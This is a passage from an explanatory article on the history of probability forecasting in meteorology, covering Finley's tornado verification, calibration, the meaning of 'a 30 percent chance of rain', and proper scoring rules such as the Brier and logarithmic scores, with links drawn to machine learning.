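# Probability forecasting in meteorology in the 1960s and 1970s and its lessons for machine learning

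## Yes-or-no forecasts and probability forecasts before 1965

A probability forecast in meteorology states as a number how likely each kind of weather is, rather than naming the weather the forecaster expects. The best-known example is the "30 percent chance of rain" in American public forecasts. The United States Weather Bureau, which became the National Weather Service in 1970, began issuing such rain forecasts nationwide in 1965. During the 1960s and 1970s, meteorologists also worked out how to score probabilities, how to check them against the weather that followed, and how well working forecasters could judge them. Machine learning, in which computer programs learn from examples, involves much the same problem of predicting under uncertainty. Its researchers mostly had their programs give one answer and counted how often it was right, though some later adopted the meteorologists' tools.

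A categorical forecast names one outcome, such as "rain", and gives no probability. A probability forecast gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, usually written as a percentage. *Probabilistic Forecasting*, a primer from the National Severe Storms Laboratory, treats a categorical forecast as a probability forecast limited to 0 and 100 percent. Taken literally, "rain tomorrow" means a 100 percent chance of rain, although few people who issue such a forecast are certain.

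The counterpart in machine learning is the classifier, a learned program that assigns a case to one of several categories, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Some classifiers also give a probability for each category. The most common measure for both classifiers and categorical forecasts is accuracy, the share of cases in which the predicted category is right. Meteorologists call it percent correct. In 1884, an American tornado forecaster unintentionally showed how badly accuracy can mislead.

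### Finley's tornado forecasts

In the spring of 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued tornado forecasts twice a day for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. For each district he stated whether conditions over the coming period, usually eight hours, would be favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, and he checked these statements as forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado". *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results for March, April and May into one table.

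| Forecast | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions (28 with a tornado and 2,680 without), or 96.6 percent of the time. He published his percentages without comment, and two months later G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that they contained a "serious fallacy". A forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2 percent of the time.

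Finley's accuracy has to be judged against the base rate, which is how often the event happens overall. (Meteorologists call the long-run figure climatology.) Tornadoes occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, a base rate of 1.8 percent, and when an event is that rare, almost any forecaster who seldom predicts it will have a high accuracy. If Finley had changed all 100 of his "tornado" forecasts to "no tornado", he would have lost 28 correct forecasts and gained 72. The net gain of 44 is the whole gap between his 2,708 correct forecasts and the 2,752 he would have had by always forecasting "no tornado". Judged by accuracy alone, he should never have forecast a tornado. In any yes-or-no forecast, predicting an event raises the expected accuracy only when the event is more likely than not, and a tornado in a given district within eight hours hardly ever is.

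Gilbert proposed two replacements. The first leaves out the 2,680 easy successes and divides the 28 hits by the 123 occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed, which gives 0.228. The second also removes the hits expected by chance. Placing 100 tornado forecasts at random among the 2,803 occasions would produce an average of 100 × 51 / 2,803 hits, or about 1.8. Subtracting this from both the numerator and the denominator gives 0.216, while the man without a map scores zero. Gilbert attributed the hits beyond chance to "skill in inference", and meteorologists still use "skill" to mean accuracy relative to a reference forecast, such as chance or the base rate.

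Later that year, the philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast (28 of 51) and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which he had raised a false alarm (72 of 2,752), which gave 0.523. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle arrived at 0.142 in 1885. Three years later he corrected plain accuracy for chance and got 0.355, but claimed no scientific value for this figure. The same 2,803 forecasts had now received scores of 0.966, 0.228, 0.216, 0.523, 0.142 and 0.355. The arithmetic was correct in every case, but the formulas differ in how heavily they count false alarms against hits and misses. A table of frequencies cannot determine how much worse a missed tornado is than a false alarm.

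The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen thought that putting a single number on the worth of a forecast was almost as impossible as putting one on the worth of a person or a nation. He looked instead at the weather that followed each kind of forecast. A tornado followed 28 percent of Finley's "tornado" forecasts and 0.9 percent of his "no tornado" forecasts. Finley's forecasts look much better this way, because a tornado was about thirty times as likely in a district with a warning as in one without. This approach is also very close to probability forecasting, since Finley's two phrases in practice meant "28 percent" and "1 percent". If he had used those numbers, the 72 warnings that no tornado followed would not have been errors, because a 28 percent forecast allows for them.

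In an 1890 paper, Nichols gave a practical reason for stating probabilities as numbers. He argued that a probability too low to justify an ordinary forecast of rain may well justify a warning of tornadoes or destructive gales, because more is at stake. People can therefore make better use of a forecast if they know how certain it is. Nichols regarded the words "probable" and "possible" as a crude way of telling them.

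Little of this reached later generations. Murphy found that meteorologists reinvented several of the scores in the twentieth century and gave them new names. For example, Doolittle's 1888 score for chance-corrected accuracy is now called the Heidke skill score, after a 1926 paper.

### The first numerical probabilities

Some eighteenth-century weather forecasts already included odds or probabilities, according to *The Early History of Probability Forecasts* (Murphy, 1998). Historians of meteorology had long credited W. E. Cooke, who published in 1906, with the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in forecasts. In a 1905 study described in *Operational NWP Postprocessing* (Glahn, 2020), Besson used 21 winters of observations from Paris to calculate how often rain followed a given air pressure or wind direction. He wrote that, with enough records, statistics could supply both the most likely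 outcome and the probability of the forecast event.

Cooke was the government astronomer of Western Australia from 1896 and its government meteorologist until 1908, according to the *Encyclopedia of Australian Science*. He pointed out that a forecaster is confident on some days and doubtful on others, yet a categorical forecast reads the same either way. He considered the forecaster's degree of confidence an important part of the prediction, and he reported forecasts that expressed it in numbers.

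In 1920, Cleve Hallenbeck went further by attaching percentages to forecasts of rain and publishing a count of what happened afterwards. According to Stallard's *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, a Weather Bureau report of the mid-1960s, the forecasts came from the Bureau's office at Roswell, New Mexico, and covered the Pecos Valley. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) uses Hallenbeck's table of 123 forecasts to explain to machine learning researchers what a good probability is.

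| Forecast probability of rain | Forecasts | Followed by rain | Share followed by rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 80–89% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 70–79% | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| 60–69% | 15 | 11 | 73% |
| 50–59% | 13 | 8 | 62% |
| 40–49% | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| 30–39% | 18 | 6 | 33% |
| 20–29% | 31 | 7 | 23% |
| 10–19% | 22 | 4 | 18% |
| 0–9% | 0 | – | – |

Calibration, which meteorologists usually call reliability, is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 45 percent chance of rain, it rains about 45 percent of the time. Checking this takes a group of similar forecasts, because a single forecast of 45 percent is compatible with both rain and sunshine. Hallenbeck gave a probability of 40 to 49 percent on 15 occasions, and rain followed on 8 of them, or 53 percent. That is a little too often, but with only 15 forecasts,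 chance can easily shift the count by two in either direction, so this row is not evidence of poor calibration.

Hallenbeck's forecasts in the table look good overall. The share followed by rain rises at every step up to the highest forecasts, where there was only one case each and rain followed every time. If we take the middle of each range as the forecast, his percentages add up to about 48 occasions with rain, and there were 52. Silva Filho and colleagues merged neighbouring rows to get larger groups and found that Hallenbeck's higher probabilities were about ten percentage points too low. He was somewhat too cautious when rain was likely, which no one could have discovered from a record of yes-or-no forecasts.

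If Hallenbeck had instead forecast "rain" whenever his probability was 50 percent or more, and "no rain" otherwise, he would have been right 88 times out of 123, or 72 percent. Always forecasting "no rain" would have been right 58 percent of the time, so he would have passed the test that Finley failed, helped by a base rate of 42 percent rather than Finley's 2 percent. But 25 of the 52 rains would have come after a forecast of "no rain". Hallenbeck had given nearly even odds of rain on 8 of those 25 occasions, which a rancher who needed to keep his hay dry would have wanted to know.

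### Resistance and local trials

Forty-five years passed between Hallenbeck's table and the nationwide programme, although forecasters had long known that they were often unsure. Stallard, who worked at the Weather Bureau's Philadelphia office, blamed the fear of criticism for forecasters too often saying "rain" or "no rain" outright when they could not do so accurately. Presumably people saw a hedged forecast as evasive but put a failed definite forecast down to bad luck.

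Forecasters usually hedged with words whose meaning varied from one forecaster to another. Stallard reported that some said "chance" when they thought the probability was 50 percent, while others said it when they thought the probability was below 20 percent. Listeners could not tell which was meant, and "likely" had the same problem. Such forecasts are also nearly impossible to check afterwards, because nobody can say how often rain should follow a forecast of "a chance of rain".

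Edward Epstein, a meteorologist who later developed a method for carrying uncertainty through numerical weather models, attributed the delay to doubts about how people would use and interpret probabilities. He wrote in 1966 that the public had these doubts, but that they were strongest among the meteorologists who had to issue the forecasts. The doubts had some basis, because a percentage is precise only if everyone agrees on what it is a percentage of, and that agreement proved harder to reach than the programme's supporters expected.

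Support for numerical probabilities grew within the Weather Bureau from about 1950. That year Glenn Brier, a Bureau meteorologist with a strong interest in statistics, published a measure for scoring probability forecasts, now known as the Brier score. He wanted probabilities mainly so that forecasts could be checked properly, while his colleague Jack Thompson argued that they would make forecasts more useful to the people who used them. Thompson also used Brier's methods to build a statistical system for predicting rain in Los Angeles. Glahn, who joined the Bureau in 1958, remembers the study as influential there.

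Small trials tested whether forecasters could put sensible numbers on their judgements. At Salt Lake City in the winter of 1949–50, forecasters attached confidence factors to their rain and temperature forecasts, with good results. At San Francisco, Halbert Root analysed four winters of forecasts and concluded that experienced forecasters could give economically useful probabilities of rain up to two days ahead. Frederick Sanders, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had forecasters in his laboratory give probabilities for many kinds of weather event, and found skill up to three days ahead. Stallard reviewed these studies before describing his own two-year trial in Philadelphia, whose results also favoured the forecasters.

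The public saw some of these numbers well before 1965. The Travelers Weather Service, a private forecasting company, began issuing rain probabilities in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1955. The Weather Bureau did so in Los Angeles as early as 1956 and in San Francisco as early as 1957. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) gives these dates. Robert Winkler taught at Indiana University's business school. Allan Murphy, who later wrote a history of the Finley affair, worked at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. Together they ran many of the experiments on how forecasters handled probabilities.

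George Cressman, a senior Weather Bureau official who became its director that year, made the decision to go nationwide. In a memorandum of 10 June 1965, reprinted in *Final Report on Precipitation Probability Test Programs* (Diemer, 1966), he told the regional directors that the Bureau should inform the public of the uncertainty in its forecasts. Statistics of past performance could do this in principle, but laymen found them hard to understand or use. He was inclined to think that "the language of probability" was the most practical way. The public would first need to be taught what the numbers meant, and some forecasters would need a short training course.

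Histories date the nationwide programme to 1965, and Murphy and Winkler (1984), in *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, describe its forecasts as intended for the general public. In the western states, however, six forecast centres and 26 local stations began producing daily rain probabilities in October 1965 with orders not to release them. More stations joined in January. In the first months, forecasters commonly handled low probabilities better than high ones, and gave 60, 70 or 80 percent too readily. Still, Diemer reported in May 1966 that nearly all the stations had become proficient. Over the first 36 hours, the local forecasters' scores were on average 21 percent better than those of a forecast that always gave the base rate. From 36 to 72 hours ahead, the advantage fell to 6 percent.

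## What "a 30 percent chance of rain" refers to

Scoring a rain forecast requires deciding afterwards whether it rained, which is not always obvious. A shower can soak one suburb and miss the next, drizzle can leave too little water to measure, and a storm can arrive ten minutes after the forecast period ends. Unless the forecaster and the checker agree beforehand on how to count such cases, the same set of 30 percent forecasts can look well calibrated to one and badly calibrated to the other. The definition of rain therefore has to specify an amount, a period and a place.

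American forecasters count rain or melted snow only if it amounts to at least 0.01 inch (about a quarter of a millimetre). The forecast period is usually twelve hours, according to the National Weather Service, although *What Does Probability of Precipitation Mean?*, a fact sheet from its Albany office, allows anything from one hour to twelve. The chance of rain at some time in an afternoon is at least as high as the chance in any single hour of it, so a weather app that shows 10 percent for each hour does not contradict a forecast of 30 percent for the whole afternoon.

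Most of the confusion is about where the rain has to fall. Winkler and Murphy explain that the US probability of precipitation (PoP) is officially an average point probability, which is the chance of measurable rain at a point, averaged over all the points in the forecast area. Forecasters generally assumed that the chance was the same everywhere in the area. If so, a listener could take the number as the chance of rain at home.

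Few people seem to have known this. *What Does the "Probability of Precipitation" Mean?* (Schaefer and Livingston, 1988) recalls a mathematician at the University of Miami who asked his colleagues in the 1960s what the Weather Bureau's percentages meant. Their answers varied, and too often the answer was "nothing". One distinguished weather researcher thought the number was the chance of rain somewhere in the area, a different and often much larger quantity.

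### Point, area and coverage

Suppose n rain gauges cover the forecast area evenly. Let Rᵢ equal 1 if gauge i collects at least 0.01 inch during the period, and 0 otherwise. A forecaster asked for "the chance of rain" could reasonably give any of these four quantities.

| Quantity | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Point probability | Chance of rain at gauge i | pᵢ = Pr(Rᵢ = 1) |
| Average point probability (the official PoP) | Point probability averaged over the area | P = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n |
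| Area probability | Chance of rain at one or more gauges | A = Pr(R₁ + … + Rₙ ≥ 1) |
| Expected areal coverage | Share of the gauges expected to get rain | C = E[(R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n] |

The average point probability and the expected areal coverage are always equal. Because Rᵢ can only be 1 or 0, its expected value is 1 × pᵢ + 0 × (1 − pᵢ), which is pᵢ. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, even when rain at one gauge makes rain at its neighbour more likely. So C equals (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n, which is P.

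Rain at any gauge is also rain somewhere in the area, so the area probability A can never be lower than the highest point probability, and therefore never lower than the average. How much higher it is depends on whether the gauges tend to get wet on the same occasions, so it cannot be calculated from the point probabilities alone.

Suppose an area has a western and an eastern half, and rain covers either all of a half or none of it. The chance of rain is 40 percent in the west and 20 percent in the east, so the PoP is the average of the two, 30 percent. The table gives the other quantities under three assumptions about how rain in the two halves is related.

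| Rain in the two halves | Both wet | One wet | Both dry | Area probability | Expected coverage | Coverage if it rains anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East gets rain only when west does | 20% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 30% | 75% |
| Independent | 8% | 44% | 48% | 52% | 30% | 58% |
| Never both | 0% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 30% | 50% |

The correct PoP is 30 percent in every row, but the chance of rain somewhere in the area ranges from 40 to 60 percent. Multiplying this area probability by the coverage in the last column gives 30 percent each time, apart from rounding. Schaefer and Livingston use this relation to explain why, for the same chance of a storm somewhere in the area, a forecaster should give a higher PoP when he expects a large storm system than when he expects one or two isolated thundershowers.

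"30 percent of the area will get rain" can therefore be a correct reading. If rain were certain over three tenths of the area and impossible over the rest, the PoP would be 30 percent, and exactly that share of the area would get rain. In general, though, 30 percent is the average coverage over many such forecasts, including those after which the whole area stays dry.

The forecasts were also hard to check, because the Weather Service generally looked at one official gauge. If that gauge were in the western half of the example area, it would record rain on 40 percent of the occasions with a correct forecast of 30 percent, and the forecaster would seem too cautious. Winkler and Murphy recommended separate forecasts for parts of an area where the chances differ. Forecasters did this occasionally, and several offices wanted to do it more often, but it took extra work and there was little evidence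 that forecasters could distinguish the chances in different parts of an area.

### What forecasters thought they were forecasting

Murphy and Winkler sent a questionnaire to Weather Service forecasters in May 1972 and describe it in *Probability Forecasts* (1974). They got back 689 of the 1,015 copies, or 68 percent. The true response rate was probably higher, since some offices seem to have received more copies than they needed.

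Only 40.1 percent of the respondents preferred the official definition of PoP. Another 35.6 percent preferred an area probability, 14.5 percent preferred expected areal coverage, and 9.8 percent gave other answers. Confusing PoP with expected areal coverage is harmless, at least if the average includes dry occasions, because both definitions then give the same number. Confusing it with an area probability is more worrying because the numbers can differ. In the example with independent halves, a forecaster using the area probability would say 50 percent and a colleague following the manual would say 30 percent, even though they agreed completely about the weather.

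The answers also indicated that forecasters sometimes departed from the official definition in their work as well as in their stated preferences. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, add that the choice of definition apparently varied with the type of precipitation, the local terrain, and whether the forecaster expected a measurable amount or only a trace.

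About half of the forecasters said that how they thought the public interpreted the numbers affected their forecasts. Some moved their forecasts closer to a definite yes or no, presumably to be more useful, while others moved them towards the base rate. Both habits worsened a forecaster's Brier score on average. Listeners who understood probabilities also received figures adjusted for those who did not. Murphy and Winkler recommended a training manual on probability for forecasters and a free brochure for the public, reasoning that if the professionals were confused, everyone else must be too.

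### The St. Louis experiment

Winkler and Murphy then tested what forecasters at the St. Louis forecast office did when asked for each quantity by name. The experiment ran from November 1972 to March 1973, and twenty rain gauges in and around the city defined the forecast area. For each twelve-hour period, the forecaster on duty gave an average point probability, separate probabilities for five of the gauges, an area probability and an expected coverage. Every response sheet included the definitions. Fourteen forecasters produced 771 sets of these eight numbers.

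The point forecasts were very good. The average point probability was within 0.002 of the average frequency of rain at the 20 gauges, 0.227. Mathematically, the average point probability should equal the forecaster's expected coverage, and it did in 93 percent of the sets. The forecasters gave all five gauges the same probability 80 percent of the time. Those gauges were all wet or all dry in 87.5 percent of the periods, so the identical probabilities were not necessarily a sign of laziness.

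The area probabilities were much worse. They averaged 24.0 percent, but rain fell on at least one of the 20 gauges in 33.2 percent of the periods. In 59 sets the forecaster gave a lower chance of rain somewhere in the area than at one particular gauge inside it, which cannot be right. In another 689 sets the area probability equalled the highest point probability. That is correct only if any rain in the area is certain to reach that gauge, but in St. Louis only 29 of the 88 periods with any rain had rain at all 20 gauges.

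When it rained anywhere, it rained on average at about 68 percent of the gauges, so the area probability should have been nearly one and a half times the average point probability. The forecasters made it only about 6 percent larger, which suggests that they were mostly repeating their usual point forecasts. They had years of practice at forecasting for one official gauge and checking their forecasts against its readings, and probably none at forecasting for twenty. If so, forecasters who thought of PoP as an area probability could still have been producing good point forecasts out of habit, and the preference for area probabilities in the questionnaire may have done less harm than one would expect.

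Forecasting for St. Louis in winter was easy in one respect, because the land is fairly uniform and the rain mostly widespread. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Experimental Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts for a Forecast Area*, repeated the exercise in the summer of 1974 at Rapid City, South Dakota, where the Black Hills make showers very local. Nine forecasters produced 222 sets of forecasts. They gave all four of the chosen gauges the same probability only 17 percent of the time, and the average probability ranged from 0.083 at the airport to 0.205 at a gauge in the hills. The observed frequencies at those two gauges were 0.117 and 0.171, so the forecasters were right to give the hill gauge a higher probability but exaggerated the difference.

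Their area probabilities were better too. They averaged 0.356 against an observed frequency of 0.405, and only five were lower than one of the same forecaster's point probabilities. Perhaps working beside the Black Hills keeps forecasters aware that rain can fall in the area without falling at the airport. The observations also match the relation between the quantities. Rain fell somewhere in the area in 40.5 percent of the periods, and in those periods it reached 30.1 percent of the gauges on average. The product, 12.2 percent, was the average frequency of rain at a single gauge.

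### How the public reads the number

Some meteorologists wanted to drop the percentages from public forecasts because surveys showed that people misread them. Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) replied in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts* that a person can understand a probability and still attach it to the wrong event. They gave a questionnaire to 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, mostly students. When asked about a 30 percent forecast, 39 percent of them chose the chance of rain at a particular point, and 56 percent chose the chance of rain somewhere in the area.

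The same people had less trouble with the probabilities themselves. Ninety percent picked the right meaning of an 80 percent forecast, although for half of them the right answer was simply "There is an 80% chance of precipitation". On a harder question, 65 percent recognised a 20 percent forecast as odds of 8 to 2 against. Most tellingly, only 28 percent gave the point reading to a forecast without a number, "precipitation is likely today", so replacing percentages with words would not have removed the confusion. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and 51 percent chose the point reading in the researchers' pilot studies elsewhere, but neither set of results shows an obvious advantage for forecasts in words.

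Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) argued in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* that people do not know what the 30 percent is a percentage of. In 2002 they asked 750 people in five cities whether a 30 percent chance meant rain in 30 percent of the region, for 30 percent of the time, or on 30 percent of days like tomorrow. About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose days, the answer the researchers counted as correct. In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens only a fifth to a third did, and the most common answer was 30 percent of the time. One person in Milan called the days interpretation "most absurd", and others thought the forecast meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain.

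These two studies conflict less than they seem to. Gigerenzer and colleagues did not offer "somewhere in the area", the most popular answer in Eugene, as an option, and "30 percent of days like tomorrow" is compatible with both a point and an area. The New Yorkers who chose the days answer understood that it might not rain at all, but it is unclear whether they knew the official definition of the event. The misreadings may also matter less in practice than their frequency suggests. On average, people who chose the days would take an umbrella on a short errand once the chance of rain reached 56 percent, compared with 54 percent for those who chose the time and 51 percent for those who chose the region.

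Some of the public's apparent ignorance comes from the wording of the questionnaires. In *Not as gloomy as we thought*, Juanchich and Sirota (2018) found that Americans rated "30% of the days like tomorrow" the hardest to understand of five interpretations, and the least correct. The researchers replaced it with rain in 30 percent of an ensemble of forecasts, many runs of a weather model from slightly different starting states. Of the people who chose one of the listed meanings, 67 percent now chose the correct one, compared with 53 percent in an earlier study that used the "days" wording. This may slightly overstate the public's understanding, because in a pilot study 29 percent took the new wording to be about the opinions of forecasters.

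The old misreadings persist. University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) reports that many Americans take a 20 percent chance of rain to mean that it will rain over 20 percent of the area or for 20 percent of the time. Research in Germany's *How well do Germans understand weather risks* (2020) reports a survey in which only a fifth of respondents knew what a 30 percent chance of rain in Berlin meant. Snopes (2023) describes a viral video that offered the area reading as a correction, explaining that 30 percent means a 100 percent chance of rain in 30 percent of the area. A 30 percent forecast does imply that rain will cover 30 percent of the area on average, but it does not mean that rain is certain in any part of it.

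Official definitions of PoP have not always been clear. The National Weather Service's *Zone Forecast Product Specifications Document* (2020) defines PoP at "a particular point" but defines a precipitation event as measurable precipitation within the area. For showery weather, it also pairs probability terms with coverage terms, matching "chance" with "scattered" and "likely" with "numerous". The National Weather Service's Albany fact sheet defines PoP much more clearly as "the chance that you will receive at least 0.01 inch at your location".

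## Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

Once the forecaster and the checker agree on what counts as rain, they need a scoring rule, which is a formula that turns a probability forecast and the outcome into a number. They have to choose the formula carefully, because a forecaster who knows it can work out which forecast will probably earn the best score, and that may not be the one he believes.

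In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Glenn Brier (1950) described forecasters who had to choose between ignoring the official score and tailoring their forecasts to it. He wrote that analysing how a forecast would affect the score was often easier than analysing the weather. His own score was an attempt to give forecasters no reason to tailor their forecasts in this way.

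### The Brier score

Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for r categories of weather on each of n occasions. Let fᵢⱼ be the probability he gives to category j on occasion i, and let Eᵢⱼ equal 1 if that category occurs and 0 if it does not. Brier's score is

P = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

Lower scores are better, and they range from 0 for a forecaster who is always certain and right to 2 for one who is always certain and wrong. A forecaster who is certain of rain on a day that stays dry scores 2 for that day because he is off by 1 on "rain" and by 1 on "no rain".

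With only two categories, the two squares are equal because the probability of no rain is one minus the probability of rain. Meteorologists now usually keep one of them. In this binary form, the Brier score of a single forecast is (f − x)², where f is the stated chance of rain and x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. The score runs from 0 to 1. A 30 percent forecast scores 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry. Scores on Brier's original scale are twice as large.

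Brier illustrated his score with ten actual forecasts, three of which preceded rain. The forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who said 30 percent every time would have scored 0.42, and one who always gave a long-run base rate of 20 percent would have scored 0.44. The 0.02 difference is the credit for predicting that the period would be wetter than usual, even without knowing which days would be wet.

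A forecasting group at the Weather Bureau had been using the score for several months on experimental six-hour rain forecasts. Some members objected at first. Brier thought most of the objectors either misunderstood the method or were disillusioned to find how rarely they could predict rain with much confidence.

### Why the honest forecast scores best

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p but states f. By his own reckoning, he will score (1 − f)² with probability p and f² with probability 1 − p. His expected score is the average of the two, weighted by those probabilities:

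p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = f² − 2pf + p = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about the weather, and he cannot reduce it by changing his forecast. The term (f − p)² is zero if the probability he states, f, equals the one he believes, p, and positive otherwise. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30 percent expects a score of 0.21 if he says so, 0.25 if he says 10 or 50 percent, and 0.30 if he rules out rain. Brier warned that a forecaster was "fooling nobody but himself" if he hoped to beat the system with unjustified zeros and ones.

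However, the score discourages small distortions much less than large ones. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30 percent but says 33 adds only 0.0009 to the expected score, which nobody would notice given how much the weather varies.

The squaring is essential. A simpler rule would use the absolute error, which is the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome. A 30 percent forecast would then score 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 if it stays dry, which looks just as reasonable. But the expected score is now

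p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = p + f(1 − 2p)

Under the absolute-error score, where lower is better, someone who believes the probability is 30 percent and forecasts f has an expected score of 0.3 + 0.4f. The honest forecast has an expected score of 0.42, while a forecast of 0 percent has the best possible, 0.30. Mitchell and Ferro, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, work through the same case and find that anyone who believes the probability is below 50 percent should state 0, and anyone who believes it is above should state 100. A forecaster trying to get the best expected score would therefore go back to making categorical forecasts.

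A computer model has no incentive to misstate its probabilities, but a poor scoring rule can still lead people to choose the worse model. Suppose it rains on 30 percent of occasions, and one model always gives a 30 percent chance of rain while another always gives 0. The absolute-error score favors the model that always gives 0, although the other gives the correct chance of rain. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, argue that this is reason enough to avoid such scores, whether or not a forecaster needs encouragement to be honest.

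Even the Brier score can encourage dishonesty if the forecaster has to choose from a list of ranges. Suppose the choice is between "0 to 10 percent" and "10 to 50 percent", and the checker scores each range by its midpoint, 5 or 30 percent. If the forecaster believes the probability is 15 percent, the honest choice is the higher range. But 15 is closer to 5 than to 30, so he expects a better score from the lower range. Mitchell and Ferro prove that midpoint scoring avoids this problem only when all the ranges have the same width.

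### Proper and strictly proper rules

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can never improve their expected score by stating a probability other than the one they believe. It is strictly proper if stating any other probability makes their expected score worse. The Brier score is strictly proper, but the absolute-error score is not proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy, and the idea back to at least the British statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

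Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. To calculate it from probabilities, the checker counts any forecast above 50 percent as "rain" and any below 50 percent as "no rain". Forecasts of 51 and 99 percent are therefore both right if it rains and both wrong if it stays dry, so a forecaster who believes 99 percent expects the same accuracy if he says 51. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024) includes the misclassification rate, which is one minus accuracy, among its examples of proper rules.

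The table gives the expected scores of a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30 percent. Lower scores are better in every column.

| Stated chance of rain | Brier score | Absolute error | Misclassification rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

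The Brier score, unlike accuracy, gives a forecaster the best expected score only when he reports the probability he believes. A forecaster graded on accuracy needs to know only whether the event's probability is above or below 50 percent. For a rare event such as Finley's tornadoes, it is almost always below, so he could say "0 percent" every time and lose almost no accuracy.

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules. In 1971, the statistician Leonard Savage published a general account of them, which Gneiting and Raftery later made rigorous. The idea is easiest to see on a graph of the forecaster's expected score against his belief p that it will rain. Each stated probability f gives a straight line, running from his score if it stays dry (at p = 0) to his score if it rains (at p = 1). Under the Brier score, every line lies on or above the arch p(1 − p) and touches it exactly where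 p = f.

The construction also works in reverse, so any arch gives a proper rule. For a forecast of f, draw the tangent to the arch at f. Its height at the 0 percent end of the graph is the score if it stays dry, and its height at the 100 percent end is the score if it rains. The rule is strictly proper if the arch has no straight stretches. The arch for accuracy consists of two straight lines that meet in a peak at 50 percent. All forecasts on the same side of the peak share a tangent, so forecasts of 51 and 99 percent get the same score.

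### The logarithmic score

In *Rational Decisions*, a 1952 paper based on a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society, Good proposed the logarithmic score, now the main alternative to the Brier score. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With the sign reversed, so that lower is better, it is the cross-entropy loss that machine learning researchers use to train classifiers. According to Bröcker and Smith, Good also suggested that the British Meteorological Office's funding should vary with its score.

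With logarithms to base 2, the units are bits. A 30 percent forecast scores −log₂ 0.3 = 1.74 bits if it rains and −log₂ 0.7 = 0.51 bits if it stays dry. A forecaster who believes p and states f expects

−p log₂ f − (1 − p) log₂(1 − f)

The slope of this expression with respect to f is proportional to (1 − p)/(1 − f) − p/f, which is zero only when f = p, so the rule is strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30 percent expects a penalty of 0.88 bits for reporting 30 percent, 0.91 bits for reporting 40 percent and 1.10 bits for reporting 10 percent.

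Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, call this score "ignorance" and explain what the bits mean. Suppose two people have the same forecast, and one learns what the weather was and tells the other. If they use the most efficient code for that forecast, with short messages for likely weather and long ones for unlikely weather, the score is the length of the message in bits. The score is therefore low when the forecast gave a high probability to the weather that occurred.

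They also interpret the logarithmic score in terms of gambling. A bookmaker sets odds from one forecast, and a gambler divides his money among the outcomes in proportion to the probabilities in another. The gambler's long-run rate of growth, in doublings per bet, is the bookmaker's average logarithmic score minus the gambler's, so the gambler makes money only if his score is lower.

If a forecaster gives an event a probability of zero and it happens, his score is infinite, and his average stays infinite however well he does later. Roulston and Smith therefore advise forecasters never to state zero unless the event is impossible. An event that happens in none of an ensemble's 50 model runs can still happen, so Roulston and Smith add an imaginary extra run and split it equally between the possible outcomes. With two outcomes, none out of 50 becomes 0.5 out of 51, or about 1 percent.

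With more than two categories, the logarithmic score also differs from the Brier score in that it depends only on the probability given to the category that occurred. Suppose two forecasters both give a dry day 60 percent, and the day is dry. The first split the remaining 40 percent equally between rain and snow, and the second put it all on rain. Both get a logarithmic score of 0.74 bits, but on Brier's original scale the first scores 0.24 and the second 0.32. The first forecaster's better score is hard to justify, since neither rain nor snow fell.

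### Ordered categories and continuous quantities

Sometimes it matters how a forecaster divides probability among the categories that did not occur. Suppose the categories are cold, normal and warm, and the day turns out warm. Forecaster A gave them 10, 50 and 40 percent, and forecaster B gave them 50, 10 and 40 percent. Both score 0.62 on Brier's original scale and 1.32 bits on the logarithmic score. Most people would say A came closer, because he put most of his misplaced probability on the neighbouring category.

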